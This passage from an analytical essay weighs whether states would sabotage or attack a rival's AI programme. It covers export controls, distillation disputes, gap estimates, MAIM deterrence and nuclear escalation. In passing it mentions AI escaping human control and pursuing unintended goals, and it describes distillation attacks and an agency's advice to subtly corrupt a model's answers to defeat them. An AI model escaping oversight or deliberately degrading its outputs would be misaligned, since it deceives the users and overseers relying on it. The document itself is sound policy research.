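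It is too early to measure the effects of the November 2026 rule, but suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which left a large gap.

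### How China has hit back

China's main countermeasure has been to restrict mineral exports. In December 2024 it responded to tighter chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers had few alternatives. During the trade war of 2025, Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down.

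Under the truce that followed in November 2025, China suspended the mineral ban. That month the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). As in the laboratory experiments, the prospect of retaliation seems to have encouraged restraint. The restraint was only partial, because the United States tightened its chip rules again a year later.

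China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" its high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But on 24 November China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. A researcher at its commerce ministry said China was being patient and still had many options. China had other reasons to avoid a fight, including a major Communist Party congress in 2027.

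China's mineral ban raises costs for the present leader, the United States, but it is harder to say whether it counts as sabotage. A ban meant only as punishment would not. China seems to have used this one mainly to bargain, which would improve its chances of winning if it got more chips as a result. But the ban has had only a slight effect on American AI so far, and China has been willing to stop when the United States makes concessions.

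### The dispute over copying

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

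Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as one over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

In September 2026 three US agencies made a stronger accusation against six Chinese companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, said that developers everywhere use the technique, and accused the United States of trying to suppress competition.

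Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges are good evidence that large-scale copying took place. The claim that copying was the core of Chinese development is harder to support. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. GPT-5 could have helped to train later versions of V3, but not the original R1.

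Like doping in sport, copying a rival's model may break the rules but is not sabotage. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copier gains less from them. This proposed defence is closer to sabotage, because the company would be spending effort to make a rival's model worse.

Distillation also makes the chip controls harder to judge. If Chinese developers can learn from models trained on chips they are not allowed to buy, the measured gap will stay small even when the controls work as intended. The gap could widen if American companies blocked the copying or kept their best models to themselves.

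### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The only physical attacks on large data centres so far were not meant to slow a rival's AI programme. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near another, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there.

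Iran was also firing at airports, ports and military bases in the region at the time. Iranian media linked the attack in Bahrain to such data centres' support for American military and intelligence work. Amazon's centres rent out computing power for many purposes, including banking and government services, and nothing in these statements suggests that Iran wanted to slow AI development. Iran was also not a serious contender to lead in AI, so it had little to gain in that contest from weakening an American company. The strikes were acts of war against an enemy's infrastructure rather than anticipatory sabotage, but they showed that a country with cheap drones can disable a modern data centre.

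## Can a state tell early which AI programme will pull ahead?

Outsiders can see which countries have the chips and electricity to train advanced AI. Since 2023 these resources have fairly reliably indicated an American lead, with China some months behind. They have been much less useful for predicting which company would be ahead a year later, and the most important advances may be invisible outside the company. Sabotaging a particular laboratory or data centre requires a guess about which laboratory will succeed, whereas the American chip controls did not require one about Chinese laboratories.

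### What outsiders can see

| Sign | How outsiders can find out | What they learn about later strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and trade records | How much a programme can train and run |
| Data centres and power | Construction, energy use | The size of a project, but not its purpose |
| Published models | Anyone can test them | Strength at the time of release |
| Staff | Hiring, job moves, research papers | Where the expertise is |
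| Better algorithms | Leaks, spying or later publication | How much a programme can get out of its chips |
| Unreleased models | Leaks or spying | What the programme can already do |

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays on how competition over AI could affect international stability. In one essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains why chips are the easiest sign to follow. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres need a lot of construction and energy, so governments can roughly estimate how much computing power their rivals have. But one country may secretly control a data centre in another, and it is hard to check what anyone uses the chips for. Better algorithms also let a company get more out of the same chips.

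Figures from Epoch AI suggest that computing power can be a misleading guide to a model's performance. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about a hundred times as much computation to train as DeepSeek's V3. Yet on Epoch's combined index of test results, Grok 3 scored 138.7 and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5, a difference within the margin of error. An analyst who knew only these computation figures would have expected a far bigger gap. DeepSeek may have saved some computation by learning from other companies' models, but an outside analyst could not have seen that.

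Chips still matter in the longer run, because a company that learns of a better method can apply it to all the chips it has.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. For any given day, its researchers work out how long ago the best American score was last equal to or below the best Chinese one, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score was last at that level just before April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so China was more than eight months behind.

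A small change in scores can greatly change the estimated gap. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as equal to o3, and the gap would have been only about six months. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max is more than 13 points wide. The gap also grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a government could get a very different estimate a week later.

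The measured gap between programmes also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind. On one set of maths contest problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

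CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. But CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found a widening gap, while independent measurements showed a roughly constant one.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the two newest American models, and an American analyst concluded that China had caught up. Axios drew a similar conclusion in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

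A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 might have been nearly level with them in some skills and well behind in others, so the size of the gap depends on which skills a government fears.

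Estimates kept changing that autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These claims can both be true, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. But they would give a government very different ideas of how urgent the danger was.

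### DeepSeek and the changing leaders

Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. Most investors had missed a public warning. In December 2024, about a month before it released R1, the model that made it famous, DeepSeek had released V3 and reported how many chips it used.

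Some observers may have overreacted to DeepSeek's R1. The model was impressive for its cost, but American companies never lost the lead on Epoch's index. A government relying on public reaction would have underestimated DeepSeek in December and perhaps overestimated it in January.

DeepSeek also lost its lead among Chinese developers. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek had regained the lead by the spring of 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers that could take the lead. Sabotaging whichever company led in one season might therefore have had little effect on who led in the next.

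A Chinese government would also have had trouble choosing an American target. By Epoch's scores, the lead among American companies passed from OpenAI to xAI, back to OpenAI and then to Google between April and November 2025, although some of the margins were tiny. The leading country did not change during those months.

### How well did forecasters do?

Past AI forecasts give some idea of how far ahead a government could plan. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

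Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the typical AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

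Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The main exception was a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had expected too much, though. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario of very fast progress, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

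These forecasts are about AI in general, so someone can misjudge how fast everybody will advance and still be right about who will lead. The errors matter for an attacker mainly because they affect how long it can safely wait. A government that expects five years to watch a rival may have only two.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public models show only part of what the leading companies have built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, for Axios) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

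A foreign intelligence service could probably find out that such models exist. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about them, and a spy can offer an employee more than a journalist can. Brundage cites research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against the most skilled state hackers.

It would be harder to find out how strong the models are. Estimates of DeepSeek V4's position were six months apart even though anyone could download and test it. A spy might have only a few test results, some internal messages and employees' conflicting impressions. A government would learn much more by stealing a copy of the model, but the theft would also close much of the gap it was worried about and give it less reason for sabotage.

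Unreleased models also distort the public estimates. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model one month after finishing it, while an American company waits five months. If the Chinese model matches an American one released seven months earlier, the real gap is eleven months.

The two governments also face different amounts of uncertainty. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and American agencies can test them soon after release. Chinese agencies have to guess at American models that may never be released.

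In tournament models, able players sometimes hide their ability to avoid sabotage. AI companies have so far had more reason to exaggerate theirs, because they need customers and investors. If they came to expect sabotage, they might publish less, and outsiders would lose one of their best sources of information.

### Could a decisive advance go unnoticed?

This question matters most for MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), the proposal that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state can act on such a threat only if it notices the bid in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that rivals might not be able to see a decisive advance, or might see it and misread it. An advance could be invisible if it were a much more efficient way of training models, which would not require building anything a satellite could photograph. DeepSeek's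 rise is an example of misreading.

Dan Hendrycks, who helped propose MAIM, and others reply that large AI projects are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that outsiders can probably see a good deal for now, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that the threat of sabotage depends on companies protecting their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but badly enough for rival states to follow their progress and interfere.

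Even if every data centre were visible, a state would still have to decide when to attack, a problem Mazarr raises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had argued earlier that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium and compare it with the amount needed for a bomb, but nobody knows what the equivalent measurement for AI would be.

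Even if large projects are hard to hide, a government might know exactly where its rival's chips are and still not know whether the model in training this month is the one to stop. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that misperceptions would multiply.

However, if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, states also have less reason to attack, because in Powell's model only a large and sudden shift in power leads to war. The worst case for both sides of the debate is a sudden advance that a company keeps secret. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely but accepts that leaders who believed in it might still act.

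### A long wait or a fast race

Sarah Kreps, who also studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues in the 2025 collection that uncertainty makes the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, the riskiest. During this period, states do not know how strong their rivals are or what they intend, and may assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. She favours moving quickly to AGI because prolonged uncertainty creates more chances for a mistake. She also thinks AGI could help governments predict how a crisis would develop.

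Brundage, by contrast, thinks governments in a hurry will cut corners on safety and security, as companies do. Cold War rivals had years to develop arms control and ways of communicating in a crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, although it would count as preventive if the rival was not about to attack.

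Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to track rivals' progress through test results and the scale of training, even if companies keep the details secret. Faster progress may undermine this assumption, since companies and states in a close race have more to lose by being open. If the strongest models stay unreleased, faster progress could make it harder to tell who is ahead for as long as that uncertainty lasts.

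The two would have to disagree about how much a race that shortens the ambiguous period raises the yearly risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk is 1% a year. Over ten years, the total risk is nearly 10%. Shortening the period to two years would reduce the total to about 2% if the yearly risk stayed the same. If the yearly risk rose to 5%, the total would again be nearly 10%.

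Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to what Brundage expected. If AGI is near, the ambiguous period will be short unless governments deliberately slow development, and Kreps's case for hurrying is weaker.

### What this means for attacking early

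In the earlier model of whether to attack early or late, q is the probability that a rival will become dangerous. An attacker that expects retaliation should attack early only if q is above 0.43. Suppose a state puts q at 0.3 for a rival country's AI effort and then looks for further signs. The table uses invented chances of seeing each sign, and its last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

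| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the rival will become dangerous | Chance of seeing it if not | q if the state sees it | q if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 95% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| A public model close to the best | 80% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| A credible report of a decisive secret advance | 50% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.18 |

Large data centres barely raise q, because nearly every serious programme has them. Their absence is more informative, but DeepSeek succeeded with relatively few chips, which is a reason not to rely too much on this sign. Only a report of a secret advance raises q above 0.43, but in this example a state that waited for one would miss half of the real dangers.

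The probability q of producing the dangerous programme is even lower for a single laboratory than for a country. If q is 0.3 for a country with six equally likely laboratories, and at most one of them will succeed, q is 0.05 for each laboratory. Early measures against a whole country's supply of chips are therefore easier to justify than an early attack on one laboratory.

The risk of noticing the danger too late lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.40 in the earlier example. The size of the feared loss matters much more. If a state thinks that falling behind in AI would be ten times as bad as the loss in that example, the threshold falls to 0.09. The state would then attack at a q of 0.3 without further evidence, and would still attack if it looked for any one of the signs in the table and did not find it.

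## Would states attack an AI programme before its advantage is clear?

Most researchers who have studied this question think a military attack is unlikely. A government would have to risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over a danger it could not yet measure. Covert sabotage and trade restrictions carry less risk, and the United States has already used export controls against Chinese AI. A military attack becomes more likely if leaders believe a rival is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage, but by then they would be acting on more than early promise.

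### Which beliefs would make an attack more likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether AGI could lead states into preventive war. They worked through three scenarios and asked how governments might behave if rapid progress continued, without predicting whether AGI would arrive. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

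Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the research in his newsletter. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in the framework:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect;
- how well an attack would work;
- how much it would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Powell's model of war supports this distinction, because in it states can avoid war by bargaining when power shifts in several small steps, but not when it shifts in one large step.

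How well an attack would work depends on how companies build AGI. If they need a few enormous data centres, the attacker has obvious targets. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

The main risk of attacking is escalation. Clark quotes a passage in which leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expect a decisive and irrevocable loss of power and think they can use force without starting a general war. They would need both beliefs. In Powell's model, no shift in power justifies a war that destroys half of what the states are dividing, and a nuclear war could easily destroy that much. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival therefore makes sense only if it is likely to stay limited.

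A government also has less to lose by fighting first if it expects its rival to attack or make extreme demands once the rival is stronger. States that attacked nuclear programmes had mostly fought the target country before. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 but have avoided direct war since.

The earlier example of early and late attacks suggests why a state might have a stronger motive to preserve its own AGI monopoly by attacking than to prevent a rival's. With retaliation, an early attack was worthwhile if the probability of danger, q, was above 0.43. Suppose a state already has AGI, and the resulting new weapons raise an early attack's chance of success from 80% to 95% and cut the loss from retaliation from 20 to 10. The threshold then falls to 0.27. The state would probably also estimate a higher q, since it knows that AGI is possible. A state trying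 to prevent a rival's monopoly has neither the new weapons nor this knowledge.

Clark points out that convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare for it but also make them more willing to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but leaves them unprepared for AI that escapes human control.

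Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take that risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

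### MAIM and the reason for its trigger

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider sabotage much more likely. In 2025 they proposed MAIM, modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The three proposers think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

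States could respond in stages, beginning with spying and covert interference, moving on to open cyberattacks if those failed, and physically attacking data centres only as a last resort. Supporters want governments to communicate this sequence clearly, so that a state considering a bid for dominance knows what it would risk.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, sets out the reasoning behind MAIM. The first country with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, improve its cyber operations and speed up military research. Together, these advances might leave even nuclear-armed rivals unable to resist. If China expected this, it might prefer risking war to letting the United States win the race.

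The trigger for sabotage is a bid for dominance because deterrence works only if restraint leaves a state better off. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to a state, a modest AI programme is worth 3, and sabotage stops a project 80% of the time. If rivals sabotage only bids for dominance, a bid is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the state is better off with the modest programme. If rivals sabotage every promising programme, the modest one is worth only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the bid, so the state is better off trying for dominance.

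Attacking a programme because it shows early promise would therefore undermine MAIM. MAIM also differs from most anticipatory sabotage in the tournament models because its usual target is already ahead. It more closely resembles the end of the three-player contest, when the players who are behind combine to sabotage the leader. But a leader could also use MAIM against a challenger that seemed about to overtake it by a wide margin.

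Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They start from the assumption that the first country to have it could gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that shares this assumption, even if it is false, has a strong reason to attack before it loses. The more persuasive the case for racing, the greater the risk of war that the race creates.

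### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM soon after it was published. Mazarr later summarised their main objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. They also doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

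A saboteur would not have to hit every target, however. It could try to corrupt one training run or cut power to the data centre running it. The MAIM proposal puts covert cyberattacks well before missiles partly for this reason. But sabotage helps less when more sites can take over the work. If each attack succeeds 80% of the time and the results are independent, an attacker that must disable five sites succeeds 33% of the time, and one that must disable ten succeeds 11% of the time.

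Mazarr also argues that the threat of attack probably won't deter progress, particularly if a state thinks it can reach superintelligence before its rival acts. The three-player model has the same weakness, because a player who could get out of reach in the first round would do so. MAIM works only if states believe that sabotage would come soon enough to stop them.

Wildeford and Delaney, among others, question whether a state would have the strategic foresight to act at all. A defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, replies that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low. It adds that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's importance as American ones.

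This reply is convincing about preparation but less so about the decision to attack. An agency can plan an operation for years without its government ever ordering it. States have considered attacking nuclear programmes much more often than they have attacked them in peacetime.

China might also watch American AI closely and still fail to recognise that it was about to produce superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China's capable intelligence agencies to follow American projects, and says American companies probably could not keep them out. But it reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

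The objection that sabotage could start a war is harder to answer. The article in AI Frontiers responds that a bid for AI dominance can itself be considered an act of war. This argument might help a government justify an attack to its allies and public. But it would not stop the other side from retaliating, because a country that sees its data centres as ordinary businesses will still regard the attacker as the aggressor.

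### How much nuclear weapons change the calculation

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might fight, thinks AGI will leave nuclear deterrence largely intact. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect critical systems from computer networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade such a rival.

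If Fearon is right, losing the AI race would be much less dangerous than MAIM assumes, because the loser could still deter an invasion. The loser might face economic decline or pressure from a stronger rival, but states would have less reason to start a war just because they might lose the race.

Rodriguez summarises an interview in which two guests argue that a first strike would have to be almost perfect to remove the danger of retaliation, and that 95% effectiveness would not be enough. If a strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, for example, 30 would survive. The guests think cyberattacks on the links between leaders and their weapons are the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. They also accept that very fast AI progress could leave rivals too little time to adapt and create dangerous periods of vulnerability.

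*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that a country with AGI under its control would dominate its rival completely. The paper compares a nuclear standoff with an AGI race. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. With I = 10 and π = 0.95, the prize must be worth at least 63 if retaliation would cost 1,000, and 537 if it would cost 10,000. The worse the retaliation, the stronger the reason to wait.

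In the paper's model of an AGI race, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on how bad a disaster would be. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway, and if the rival succeeds, the country that waited may end up with nothing. This result is about deploying a risky AI system, not attacking another country's programme, but it still shows why a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel it couldn't wait.

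The early-or-late illustration shows how sensitive the decision is to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a state would lose 1,000 by falling behind in AI and 10,000 in a nuclear war. Early and late attacks have the same costs and success rates as before. Both carry the same risk of nuclear war, which replaces the previous figure for retaliation.

| Chance that an attack leads to nuclear war | Attacking early is better if q is above |
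|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.26 |
| 3% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 8% | Never |

If an attack carried no risk of nuclear war, large stakes would justify attacking even a rival that is very unlikely to become dangerous, but at an 8% risk an attack is not justified even if the rival is certain to become dangerous. If leaders thought that domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war, a loss of 10,000, they would attack at the same 8% risk whenever q was above 0.21. Disagreement over preventive war is therefore partly disagreement over how much worse nuclear war would be than losing the AI race.

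A war could also begin without a decision to attack an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues note that factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis over the island would end in war. Export controls may add to this danger. If China cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less than the United States when a war stops the factories.

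### Sabotage as a game between two countries

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In it, both countries would gain from cooperating, which would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

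As an invented example, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI. Each makes the competition less stable. The effect of repetition is unusual because the prospect of future punishment often helps players cooperate. That threat may not help much if one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

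Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others or AI that pursues unintended goals. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage makes the race less safe and lowers each country's payoff by 2. If a country expects the other to hold back, it now gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by sabotaging. If it expects sabotage, it gets 0 by sabotaging and −1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

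The first result follows directly from the payoffs, so it is weak evidence that real governments would choose sabotage. Those payoffs exclude the possibility that an attack does the attacker more harm than good, which is the main objection to attacking a nuclear-armed country. Root's result is more plausible for hacking and trade restrictions than for air raids.

### What the United States has been advised to prepare

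CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI;
- one is on the cusp of it;
- one has it and the other does not;
- both have it.

Choices and risks change as each country gets closer to AGI. Stokes adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't see it. A policy of intervening when China reaches the cusp of AGI would then lack a clear starting point, much as MAIM lacks a clear threshold.

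Stokes recommends that the United States conduct a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Press coverage focused on a stronger passage in the report. Stokes does not recommend an attack now, but thinks circumstances could arise in which Washington should consider bombing the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, possibly even before China had finished building it. Government agencies would have to choose the targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war.

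Some of the report's other conclusions weaken the case for an early strike. A country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at an acceptable cost. AGI has become a higher priority in Chinese policy, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A state that expects to copy a breakthrough soon has less to lose by waiting.

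RAND has run exercises in which participants advise an imaginary US government during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one called Two Moonshots, whose players wanted a quick way to judge whether a rival's AGI would give it a durable advantage. A government would need that information before deciding whether to attack. But players risk nothing by asking for it in an exercise, so their caution is weak evidence of what leaders would do under real pressure.

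### How to make an early attack less attractive

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI development. A country can protect its programme so that an attack seems unlikely to work, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rival so that peace looks better than attacking. He stresses that a leader's fear of a disarming strike can lead to an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

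The next table applies Mueller's approaches to the original illustration with retaliation, in which falling behind costs 100 and retaliation costs 20.

| Change | Attacking early is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Protection makes early and late attacks 20 percentage points less likely to work | 0.50 |
| Retaliation costs the attacker 40 | 0.63 |
| Retaliation costs 40, but the victim identifies the attacker only half the time | 0.43 |
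| Reassurance halves the feared loss | 0.75 |

Mueller warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may be hard to trace. Threats of punishment therefore deter these covert methods, which a state would probably try first, less effectively than they deter missile strikes.

A programme can also be in more danger while its protection is being built. Suppose a country announces that within two years it will spread its data centres across enough sites that a late attack would fail. In the example with a loss of 1,000 and a loss of 20 from retaliation, this lowers the threshold for attacking now from 0.09 to 0.04. Israel had a similar reason to bomb Osirak before the reactor was fuelled. A country can avoid giving its rival such a deadline by strengthening its programme quietly or from the beginning.

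To reassure its rivals, a country has to overcome the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a negotiated agreement needs a large penalty for breaking it. Other countries can impose one by shunning the offender and reducing trade or military cooperation with it. But this may do little to deter a country that expects superintelligence to make it far richer and stronger than the rest of the world.

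In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to live through the arrival of AGI rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, being second would be less dangerous, so the United States would have less reason to attack early. China might still attack an American programme if China did not have similar protection.

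### How the tournament models apply to AI

Applying the tournament models to rival states requires some assumptions, because economists developed them for other purposes. The comparison assumes that the United States is the front-runner, that China is the challenger, and that each government acts as a single player except where companies are involved. The table shows who has a reason to attack early under each condition, other things being equal.

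| Condition | Who has more reason to attack early |
|---|---|
| The front-runner can weaken the challenger cheaply, a little at a time | The front-runner |
| One large attack could reverse the order | The challenger |
| The loser expects its rival to dominate it | Whoever expects to lose |
| Second place is worth nearly as much as first | Nobody |
| Others would share the benefit but not the cost | Nobody |
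| The victim can recover before the contest ends | Nobody |
| The victim can identify the attacker and retaliate heavily | Nobody |

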